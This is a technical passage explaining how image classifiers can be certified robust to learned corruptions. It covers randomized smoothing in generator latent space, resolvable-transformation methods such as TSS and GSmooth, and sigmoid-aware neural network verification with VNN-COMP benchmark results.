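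Methods that sample many different harmful images could eventually combine the two approaches. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) moves a group of weighted samples through the 512-dimensional latent space of a face generator towards images that a gender classifier gets wrong. The resulting samples for one face have distinct styles, whereas a deterministic search returns a single answer. The search takes 300 steps, but it need not generate an image at each step because the classifier works directly on latent vectors. The face experiment is only a visual demonstration, with no accuracy figures to compare with random draws.

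## Can random sampling in latent space certify a classifier?

A gradient search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. Smoothing replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on randomly perturbed copies of the input. If the majority is large enough, no change within a certain radius can alter the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the usual version, which adds noise to pixels, in 2019. In 2020 Wong and Kolter instead added the noise in the latent space of their generator.

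### How a vote becomes a radius

The pixel version needs an ordinary classifier h and a noise level σ. The program adds a fresh normal draw with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs h on the result, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that h returns most often. If h returns "frog" with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns "frog" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

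R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

Among all classifiers that return "frog" with probability p when the noise is centred at the original point, the proof finds the one whose probability of "frog" falls most when the centre moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "frog" on the near side. For "frog" to have probability p, the boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. If the centre moves a distance r towards the boundary, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps its majority for "frog" up to at least that distance, so the proof requires no knowledge of how h works.

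Randomised smoothing with pixel noise cannot certify a classifier against ordinary changes of light. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.2 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 11.1. Certifying that distance with 10,000 votes takes noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 on every colour value, which would make the photograph unrecognisable to any classifier.

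In the latent version, the program keeps the clean image x fixed and draws the noise in the normalised latent vector u. The defender picks a single noise level σ, unlike the prior network's σ(x). With x fixed, the generator followed by the classifier is a function from about 512 numbers to a label, so the same theorem applies. The majority label over the images g(u, x) stays the same if the centre of the noise moves from zero to any latent vector shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

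Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. For each test image, Wong and Kolter used 100 draws to pick a candidate label and 10,000 fresh draws to count how often the classifier returned it. Using the same draws for both would bias the count upwards. A standard formula for such counts then gives a lower bound on p that is wrong at most once in 1,000 times. The program uses this bound in place of p to calculate the radius, and abstains if the bound is one half or less. For example, if 9,900 of the 10,000 draws return the candidate label, the lower bound is about 0.987, which certifies a radius of 2.7 at σ = 1.22.

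Certification works only if the classifier h labels noisy images well, so h is trained on images generated with the same latent noise. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 100 million generator calls, about three times the number of search steps in Wong and Kolter's adversarial training run, although the generator calls need no gradients.

### How much noise is enough

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all 10,000 draws give the same label, the lower bound on p is the 10,000th root of 0.001, or 0.9993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ. This limit grows slowly with the number of draws, reaching about 4.3σ for a million unanimous votes.

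Wong and Kolter used this limit to choose their noise levels. They wanted the largest certifiable radius to match the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the encoded corruptions (2.7, 3.9 and 10.2), so they divided each by 3.2 to get noise levels of 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19. The noise lengths below are approximated as σ√512, which is accurate to within a few per cent in this many dimensions.

| Noise level σ | Typical length of the noise | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
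|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 19 | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 28 | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 72 | 86.7% (doubtful) | 39.4% | 0% |

Certifying a radius of 2.7 at σ = 0.84 requires the classifier to label all 10,000 generated images correctly, which it did for about a third of the test photographs. It also did so for the 15.3% certified at radius 3.9 with σ = 1.22. Many of the other photographs may have missed certification at these radii because the classifier mislabeled only a few generated images.

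The 86.7% in the last row is probably a mistake. It equals the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images at this noise level, so every photograph that the classifier got right would have to be certified at radius 2.7. Certification at that radius takes about 81% of the votes, and at radius 3.9 it takes about 90%. If both figures in the row were correct, nearly half of all test photographs would have a vote share between 81% and 90%, and practically no correctly labelled photograph would fall below 81%. Such an abrupt cutoff is unlikely. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius or exceed clean accuracy, so the true value lies between 39.4%, the figure at radius 3.9, and 86.7%.

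No photograph was certified at radius 10.2 under any noise level. The two smaller values of σ, 0.84 and 1.22, are too small to certify that radius, but σ = 3.19 was chosen to make it possible. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise needed for smoothing is too long, with a length of about 23, near the edge of the perturbation set. That length is right for σ = 1, since √512 is 22.6. At σ = 3.19 the length is about 72, more than two and a half times the full radius of 28. Nearly every vote is then on an image from a part of latent space where the decoder had almost no training, and one wrong label among the 10,000 is enough to lose the certificate.

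The difficulty is that the length of the noise grows with the number of latent dimensions k, as σ√k, while the certifiable radius stays at most 3.2σ. To keep typical draws inside the ball of radius 28, σ can be at most about 1.24, which limits the certifiable radius to about 4. Certifying a whole ball while drawing mostly from inside it would require √k to be at most 3.2, or no more than ten latent dimensions. The two-dimensional nuisance codes that Robey and colleagues used would meet this limit, but a generator with so few dimensions reproduces recorded weather less closely.

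### What the certified radii cover

Wong and Kolter note that radius 3.9 covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression, so even a small certified radius is meaningful for those changes. Snow, frost and fog lie beyond radius 5, and the only noise level that could have reached them certified nothing at 10.2. The 2020 results therefore include no certificate for typical severe weather.

Certified accuracy is also well below accuracy under the gradient search. The adversarially trained classifier kept 66.1% accuracy at radius 3.9 and 55.6% at radius 10.2 under that search, while the certified accuracy of the other classifier was 39.4% and 0%. The two classifiers were trained differently, so the gap reflects both differences in training and the looseness of the proof.

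For lighting, Wong and Kolter trained a smoothed material classifier at σ = 6.90, chosen so that the largest certifiable radius would be 17, the full radius of the lighting set. It certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, the median distance of the recorded lighting conditions. The maximum radius of 17 is 2.46 times σ, which corresponds to a unanimous vote of about 1,000 draws rather than 10,000. With 10,000 draws, σ = 5.3 would have been enough to reach 17. The noise vectors typically had length 110 in the 256-dimensional latent space, more than six times the radius of the set, which may explain the classifier's low accuracy under recorded lighting.

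Smoothing certifies each pixel separately, so the 12.4% is a lower bound on the share of pixels whose label survives every shift of the noise up to that radius. The figure is low, but a search for one worst light per photograph could not measure that share. Each certificate has a small chance of error, though. If the confidence level is the same 0.001 for each pixel, a photograph of 125 × 187 pixels could average up to about 23 wrong certificates.

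### Which image does the classifier receive?

All of these certificates concern votes over images generated from the clean photograph x. In use, a smoothed classifier receives only the changed photograph x̃ and has to generate its noisy copies from that.

Suppose the weather corresponds to a latent vector δ, so that x̃ = g(δ, x). The latent certificate covers the vote over

h(g(δ + v, x)), with v drawn from the noise,

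which applies one change, with a shifted latent vector, to the clean image. The deployed classifier votes over

h(g(v, g(δ, x))),

which applies a second change on top of the first. For pixel noise the two votes are identical, because (x + δ) + v = x + (δ + v). A neural generator has no such property unless someone builds it in, and the certificate then does not carry over to the received image.

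A generator with one latent variable, u, shows how badly it can fail. Let g(u, x) = (0.8 + 0.1u)x, where x is the clean photograph. The centre of the set, u = 0, is then a somewhat darkened copy of x. The centre of Wong and Kolter's corruption set need not be the clean image either. The classifier answers "day" if the average colour value is above 0.38, and the clean photograph averages 0.5. The generated copies average 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.1u), which is above 0.38 whenever u is above −0.4. Because this boundary is flat, the certified radius around u = 0 is 0.4, minus a small loss from sampling.

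Suppose the real change is δ = −0.3, which is inside that radius. The camera delivers a photograph with an average of 0.385, which the unsmoothed classifier still labels "day". The smoothed classifier darkens it again before voting. A copy then passes the threshold only if v is above 1.87, so at σ = 1 about 97% of the votes are for "night". The certificate is mathematically correct, but it describes a vote that requires the clean photograph, which a deployed system does not have.

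The average results from 2020 suggest that a second corruption need not do much harm. The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.84 labelled 92.5% of recorded corruptions correctly. If the votes used copies generated from the corrupted photograph, as the prediction procedure implies, the classifier still labelled most images correctly after they had been corrupted twice. But this figure is an average over 12 recorded corruptions of each photograph, and a certificate has to hold for the worst change in the ball.

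The lighting generator might avoid the problem at σ = 1, the noise level of its training prior. It trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene, so a perfect version would produce the same range of lighting from any photograph of that scene. The vote at σ = 1 would then be nearly the same for every photograph of a room, as long as each one showed enough of the room to reconstruct it. This reasoning doesn't apply at σ = 6.90, because the generator trained on few latent vectors of that length.

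### Changes that combine into one

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, worked out when a certificate does apply to the received image. They call a change resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other setting. Written with the generator's symbols, the condition is

g(v, g(δ, x)) = g(γ(v), x),

where γ depends on δ but not on the image. It must be smooth, must not send two different values of v to the same place, and must have a Jacobian (the matrix of its rates of change) that never becomes singular. If γ(v) is simply δ + v, the change is additive and the certificate from pixel noise carries over without alteration.

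The generator g(u, x) = (1 + 0.1u)x is resolvable but not additive. Darkening with δ = −3 and then brightening with v = 2 multiplies the image by 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, which corresponds to u = −1.6. Adding the settings would give −1, or a factor of 0.9. In general, γ(v) = δ + (1 + 0.1δ)v. A vote over noisy copies of the darkened photograph is therefore a vote over copies of the clean one, with noise centred at −3 and 30% narrower. A theorem of Li and colleagues covers such cases. It bounds how far the vote under one noise distribution can fall under another, again through the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Sometimes a different parameterization avoids the complication. With g(u, x) = exp(0.1u)x, the same family of brightness changes becomes additive.

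Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Blurring with radius 3 and then radius 4 is the same as blurring once with radius 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Shifting an image is also additive when its border is filled by reflection. Combinations of blur, shift, brightness and contrast remain resolvable. Blur settings are never negative, so Li and colleagues could use one-sided noise, and they found that exponential noise gives a larger certified radius than Gaussian noise.

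Rotation fails the test because each turn has to interpolate between pixels, so turning a picture by 15° twice does not give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 30° once. For such changes, Li and colleagues go back to pixel noise. They rotate the image by many angles across the range, certify the prediction within a ball of pixel changes around each rotated copy, and compute an upper bound on how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest copy. If that distance is smaller than the certified radius, the prediction is certified for every angle in the range. The method achieved 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° either way.

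In principle, this covering method could also work for a learned perturbation set. The defender would generate images from a grid of latent vectors and bound how much the decoder's output can change between neighbouring grid points. Pixel noise acts the same way on any image, so the certificate would apply to the photograph the camera delivers. The grid is practical with two latent dimensions, but with 512, even two values per dimension give more than 10^154 images.

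Later work improved certification for resolvable changes but did not extend it to other kinds. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, certify any combination of resolvable changes by numerically bounding how fast the smoothed probability can change as the settings change. A check at one setting then covers a path of settings leading to it from the unchanged image. For ImageNet photographs with brightness shifts of up to 0.2 and translations of up to 56 pixels, they certified 46% accuracy, against 2% for the TSS method. They name the restriction to resolvable changes as their main limitation.

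### A surrogate network for everything else

Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation are not resolvable. Averaging a picture over blocks of two pixels and then over blocks of three, for example, gives a result that no single block size produces. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, certify such changes by imitating them with a neural network whose structure makes the proof possible. The network computes

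τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the setting θ of the change, such as the strength of a blur. F₂ encodes the image. The network adds the two codes, and H turns the sum into the changed image.

Adding the codes makes the change nearly additive. If the code of an already blurred photograph differed from the code of the clean one by exactly what F₁ would add, a second blur would be equivalent to increasing the setting. In a real network the two don't match exactly, so Hao and colleagues add a second kind of noise, with as many dimensions as the image, directly to the sum of the codes. A received photograph whose code is slightly off is then still a plausible sample from the noise around the ideal code, so the vote changes only by a limited amount.

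Their main theorem states that the smoothed label cannot change as long as the setting stays within a radius

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / 2M,

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. In the version they use in practice, F₁ is linear and both kinds of noise are normal, and then

M = the largest value of √(1/σ₁² + J²/σ₂²).

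Here σ₁ is the noise level for the setting and σ₂ is the noise level for the hidden layer. J measures the mismatch between how fast the code of the changed image moves as the setting changes and how fast F₁ moves it. The maximum is over all allowed settings. With no mismatch, M is 1/σ₁. If the runner-up also gets all the remaining votes, the radius is the familiar σ₁Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and the largest J is 0.2, then M is √(4 + 4), or 2.83 instead of 2, and the mismatch reduces the radius by 29%. Raising σ₂ to 0.2 would lower that loss to 11%, but the extra noise would make the generated images harder to classify. Hao and colleagues observed this trade-off for rotational blur on CIFAR-10. Across 16 combinations of the two noise levels, certified accuracy ranged from 16.1% to 48.4% and was highest at moderate values of both.

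A further theorem accounts for the difference between the network and the real blur. If the two outputs never differ by more than ε, the certified radius for the real change is more than R(1 − Aε). The constant A depends on how steeply the imitation network's layers respond to their inputs, not on the classifier. Hao and colleagues report that this correction is negligible in practice, and their certified accuracies include it. But the theorem requires the bound ε to hold at every setting in the range, and testing a fitted network at sample settings only estimates it. This is a minor concern for a blur program with one parameter, which can be run at thousands of settings.

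The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last two columns show accuracy under a gradient search over the setting. The search averages its gradients over the random noise so that the voting does not make the classifier look more robust than it is.

| Change | Certified, GSmooth | Certified, TSS | Under attack, GSmooth | Under attack, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 67.4% | 63.6% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
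| Translation | 82.2% | 80.8% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| Rotation, up to 10° | 65.6% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotational blur | 39.7% | None | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Defocus blur | 25.0% | None | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| Zoom blur | 44.6% | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pixelation | 45.3% | None | 49.2% | 38.2% |

A smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For defocus blur, these are 25.0% and 25.5%, so a tighter proof could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Any larger gain would have to come from better training. In the rotation row, an ordinary network loses little accuracy under attack, and smoothing adds only 3 points.

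Korzh and colleagues later listed GSmooth at 0% certified accuracy for blur on CIFAR-10, whereas Hao and colleagues reported 67.4%. The two papers may have used different blur ranges or noise, so it isn't safe to combine their figures. Korzh and colleagues also object that training a network to imitate each image change does not scale to large datasets.

### Could the same proof cover a learned set?

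The changes certified with GSmooth do not include snow, frost or fog. Each is described by at most a couple of numbers, while the CIFAR-10-C generator uses about 512, partly to place the random detail in weather effects.

Wong and Kolter's corruption decoder is still close in structure to what the proof requires. Its first convolution runs over the image and an extra channel made from the latent vector. This is the same as convolving each with its own filters and summing the results, so the decoder already adds a code for the change to a code for the image. The remaining layers act as H. One difference from the proof's requirements is that the prior network computes the centre and scale of the latent vector from the image, so a foggy photograph gets a different scaling from the clean one. Training the CVAE with the same fixed prior for every image would remove this difference.

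Bounding the mismatch would be much harder over a ball in 512 dimensions than for a change with one parameter. With one parameter, evaluating J at closely spaced settings gives a fairly reliable maximum. In 512 dimensions, a program would have to rely on a gradient search, which could miss the largest J. The computed M would then be too small and the stated radius too large, which is the weakness of attack-based tests that certification is supposed to remove. The hidden-layer noise would also be added to latent noise that already produced images too poor to certify at radius 10.2.

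## Can a verifier prove robustness over the whole set?

Randomized smoothing certifies a vote over randomly perturbed copies of an image, with a small chance that the certificate is wrong. A neural network verifier instead tries to prove that an ordinary classifier is robust, without sampling. In 2022, Wu and colleagues applied a verifier to learned perturbation sets. Their proofs cover only small regions near the centre of each set, for classifiers much smaller than those in common use.

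### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. For pixel noise, the region might be all images within 8/255 of a frog photograph, and the condition might be that the network classifies them as "frog". The verifier may prove that every input in the region meets the condition, find an input that violates it, or stop or time out without an answer.

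Most layers of a network only multiply and add, which makes them easy to analyse. The units between them are harder. The most common kind, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, and the unit is linear in each. Thirty such units could require over a billion cases. Verifiers therefore use a procedure called branch and bound. They first enclose each unit's output between straight lines, which gives quick but loose bounds on the final answer, and split cases only where those bounds are too loose for a proof.

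### Joining the generator to the classifier

Wu and colleagues attach the classifier h to the end of the generator g and treat the two as a single network. The clean image x stays fixed, so the input is the normalised latent vector u:

Q(u) = h(g(u, x)).

The classifier is robust over the learned set if Q(u) is the correct label for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. This has the same form as robustness to pixel noise, so existing verifiers can in principle handle it. The prior network adds no difficulty because μ(x) and σ(x) are constants when x is fixed, so z = μ(x) + σ(x)u is just one more linear step.

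The verifier's input limits must be linear, so they cannot describe a round ball exactly. The experiments therefore presumably use a box in which each entry of u lies between −ε and ε. The box contains the ball of radius ε, so a proof for the box also holds for the ball. With the eight latent entries that Wu and colleagues used, the box's corners lie about 2.8ε from the centre.

The verifier's proof applies to the classifier's answer on the changed image that a camera would deliver, whereas a latent smoothing certificate applies to a vote that cannot be computed without the clean photograph.

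### Why sigmoids cause trouble

Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, ρ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), or the similar tanh function, to keep each colour value within a fixed range. There is one sigmoid per colour value, so a generator has 784 of them for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A sigmoid is curved, so it can't be split into a finite number of exactly linear pieces.

The verifiers available in 2022 drew straight lines around each sigmoid once and could not tighten them if they were too loose for a proof. Wu and colleagues point to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, which solved 29 of 35 pixel-noise problems from a 2021 competition. It stopped on the other six before its five-minute limit, apparently because it could make no further progress.

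### Abstract, prove, examine, refine

The remedy is counter-example-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique for checking software and hardware. The program starts with loose bounds on the sigmoids and tightens them only where a false counter-example appears.

For example, suppose a lamp moves from one side of a room to the other. The generator has one latent entry u between −1 and 1. It gives the left half of the picture the value ρ(2u) and the right half the value ρ(−2u), where ρ is the sigmoid. The two values add up to 1, so the average is always 0.5, and a classifier that answers "day" when the average exceeds 0.38 is right for every u. The verifier has to prove this while handling the two sigmoids separately.

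1. **Abstract.** Each sigmoid's input t runs from −2 to 2, and its output runs from 0.12 to 0.88. The curve is flattest at the ends, where its slope is 0.105. A line with that slope through the left end stays below the curve, and a parallel line through the right end stays above it. At t = 0 the lines are at 0.33 and 0.67, and the curve is at 0.5. The verifier now allows any output between the lines.
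2. **Try to prove.** If both halves take their lowest allowed values, the average is 0.33 and the answer is "night". The proof fails, and the verifier returns a counter-example, say u = 0 with both halves at 0.33.
3. **Examine.** The real sigmoid gives 0.5 at t = 0, so the generator cannot produce this picture. If every value had matched its sigmoid, the counter-example would have been a real failure and the program would have stopped there.
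4. **Refine.** The program adds a bent lower bound through the point (0, 0.5). To the left it follows the tangent, with slope 0.25. To the right it follows the straight line to the end of the curve, with slope 0.19. Both pieces stay on or below the sigmoid, so the bound keeps every real output and removes the false value of 0.33. The other half of the picture gets the same bound.
5. **Repeat.** With the new bounds, the two halves add up to at least 0.93. The average is then at least 0.465, which is above 0.38, and the proof succeeds.

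A bound with two straight pieces splits into two linear cases, just as a ReLU does, so an existing verifier can process it. Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces are always enough to exclude a false point. They choose the slopes according to where the point lies relative to the sigmoid's inflection, where the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. They also prove that if the loop reports success, the property holds for the original network. The loop may still take many rounds, so the experiments had a time limit.

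Each bent bound increases the number of cases, so the program adds them sparingly. It adds at most 30 in the first round, and the limit doubles each round. Wu and colleagues also tried giving every sigmoid bounds with two or three pieces from the start. On the smallest MNIST networks, this certified an average radius of 0.137, compared with 0.157 for the gradual method. Three pieces did better than two on only one of six pairs of networks.

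### How large a region can be proved?

Wu and colleagues trained a separate CVAE for each kind of change, following Wong and Kolter's method. The MNIST generators had one hidden layer of 200 or 400 units, and the classifiers had two hidden layers, ranging from 32 and 32 units to 128 and 64 units. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had two convolutional layers of three filters each and then a layer of 25 units. Their underlying verifier was the open-source program Marabou.

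The first experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness for a given image. The radius grew in steps of 0.02, with 20 minutes allowed per attempt. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest networks, taken over the first 100 test images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Change and networks | Straight lines only | With case splitting | With refinement |
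|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear, smallest | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST shear, largest | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, smallest | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 fog, largest | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Across all ten pairs of networks, refinement increased the radius by 5 to 13% over case splitting alone. It also took longer, and for the smallest MNIST networks the average time at the largest proved radius rose from 8 to 84 seconds. Most of the improvement over the simplest method came from case splitting, which earlier verifiers could already do.

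The second experiment fixed the radius and, for each type of change, counted how many of 100 correctly labelled images the verifier could prove robust. The classifiers were trained in the ordinary way, without changed images.

| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
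| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a table to find which changes need more training. The rows are hard to compare because each generator has its own scale, so a radius of 0.2 may be a slight brightening in one and a strong slant in another. A proof may also be missing only because the verifier ran out of time.

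Even the largest radius, 0.5, covers little of what the generators can produce. All eight entries of a random draw from the prior fall between −0.5 and 0.5 about once in 2,000 draws. For a radius of 0.1, all eight fall within the range about once in 600 million draws. Wong and Kolter's radius rule would probably have given a much larger set.

Every changed digit in the shear training data had a noticeable slant, so the centre of the ball, u = 0, should decode to a digit with a typical slant. A proof at radius 0.1 therefore covers images close to that slanted digit, and may leave out both the upright digit and the most slanted versions.

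### Which training made proofs easiest?

Wu and colleagues compared four classifiers on sheared digits. At radius 0.05, the verifier certified 97.2% of correctly labelled images for the classifier trained with a generator, 91.4% for invariant risk minimisation, 91.0% for adversarial training on pixel noise and 73.2% for ordinary training. At radius 0.1, the classifier trained with a generator still had the most proofs, but invariant risk minimisation had the fewest, so a ranking at one small radius can be misleading.

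The generator-trained classifier's result may come from worst-case search. Wu and colleagues call the method model-based dataset augmentation, which normally means training on random draws, but the settings they list for it include ten gradient steps and a search radius of 1.0. If they trained on worst cases, the result supports latent adversarial training and gives no direct evidence about random draws.

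### A benchmark for other verifiers

The Marabou team turned the sheared digits into a benchmark for VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers run on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem joins a generator to an MNIST classifier, with 342,000 to 855,000 parameters in total. The joined network's 792 inputs are the 784 pixels of the clean digit, which stay fixed, and the eight latent entries.

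Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, give the results for the 72 problems.

| Tool | Proofs | Counter-examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 67 | 5 | 72 |
| PyRAT | 66 | 5 | 71 |
| NeuralSAT | 66 | 5 | 71 |
| Marabou | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| NNV | 0 | 4 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN solved most problems in a few seconds, and it needed about 12 seconds for the one that no other tool solved. That year its developers had extended branch and bound from ReLUs to curved functions such as the sigmoid. In the lamp example, cutting the range of t at 0 and drawing new lines on each half also gives a proof. Refinement around counter-examples is therefore one of several ways to tighten the bounds, and by 2023 other tools did better on the problems that Marabou's own team had submitted. The competition report does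 not state the radii, so the 72 results don't show how much of each learned set the tools can handle.

The benchmark remained in 2024, when the organisers divided the problems into two tracks. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it in the regular track, which required votes from at least half the participants. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and α,β-CROWN finished with 1,200 points on 12 benchmarks, so it must have had the top score on the sheared digits, alone or tied.

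The competition has grown since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A seventh edition took place in Lisbon in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the sheared digits were still among the problems in those two years.

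The competitions have also exposed errors in verifiers. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for all 200 problems on a set of small vision transformers. Developers of α,β-CROWN then found a fault, which the Marabou team traced to an outside optimisation program. No tool gave a wrong answer on the sheared digits, but a fault in a verifier or in software it relies on can make a proof wrong.

### What the proof covers

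A proof over a learned set applies only to the generator's outputs, and a poor generator can make proofs easier to find. In the extreme case, the generator's output doesn't depend on u, so the set for each digit contains only one image, and the verifier will certify any digit whose image the classifier labels correctly.

Wu and colleagues propose dealing with a poor generator by having people inspect the counter-examples. If a counter-example is a readable 7 that the classifier misclassifies as a 1, the classifier needs more training. If it is an unreadable smear, the generator needs more training, perhaps with more data for that part of the latent space. They compare this process to how verification teams in industry repeatedly revise their specifications with the engineers who build the product.

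Inspection works well for failures, but a successful proof leaves no image to inspect. Nobody would notice from the proofs alone that the generator had left out the most slanted digits. Detecting that requires measuring the approximation error on held-out images. Wu and colleagues show a figure of sampled images for their own generators. The fog generator is especially doubtful because it has only eight latent entries to describe a random texture.

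### How far from the networks in use?

Based on the listed layers, the CIFAR-10 classifiers in these experiments have only about 2,000 to 4,000 parameters, while the WideResNet that Wong and Kolter trained on the same dataset has roughly 36 million. In 2022, Wu and colleagues said the popular ResNet and DenseNet designs were too large for their method, but they expected verifiers to improve quickly.

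Verifiers have since handled much larger generators, though for different questions. One benchmark in the 2023 and 2024 competitions joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier must determine whether the estimate stays close to the distance requested from the generator. These networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers. In 2023 α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counter-examples in 13. Each problem covers small ranges of five inputs, and the images are at most 64 × 64 pixels.

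Another 2024 benchmark joins an image generator to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the idea to driving by joining a decoder to a controller that works from camera images. It verifies the pair over flat-sided regions of the latent space, and illustrates this with two latent dimensions.

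These results are for controllers and generators, and none shows that a classifier of ordinary size withstands learned fog or lighting. The size and dimension of the input region matter at least as much as the number of parameters. In 2023 α,β-CROWN also proved 15 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but on a benchmark where some problems change only a single pixel. With eight latent entries, a verifier can halve every range once and check 256 smaller boxes, where its bounds are tighter. Wong and Kolter's corruption generator has about 512 entries, and halving each range once would produce more boxes than any computer could check.
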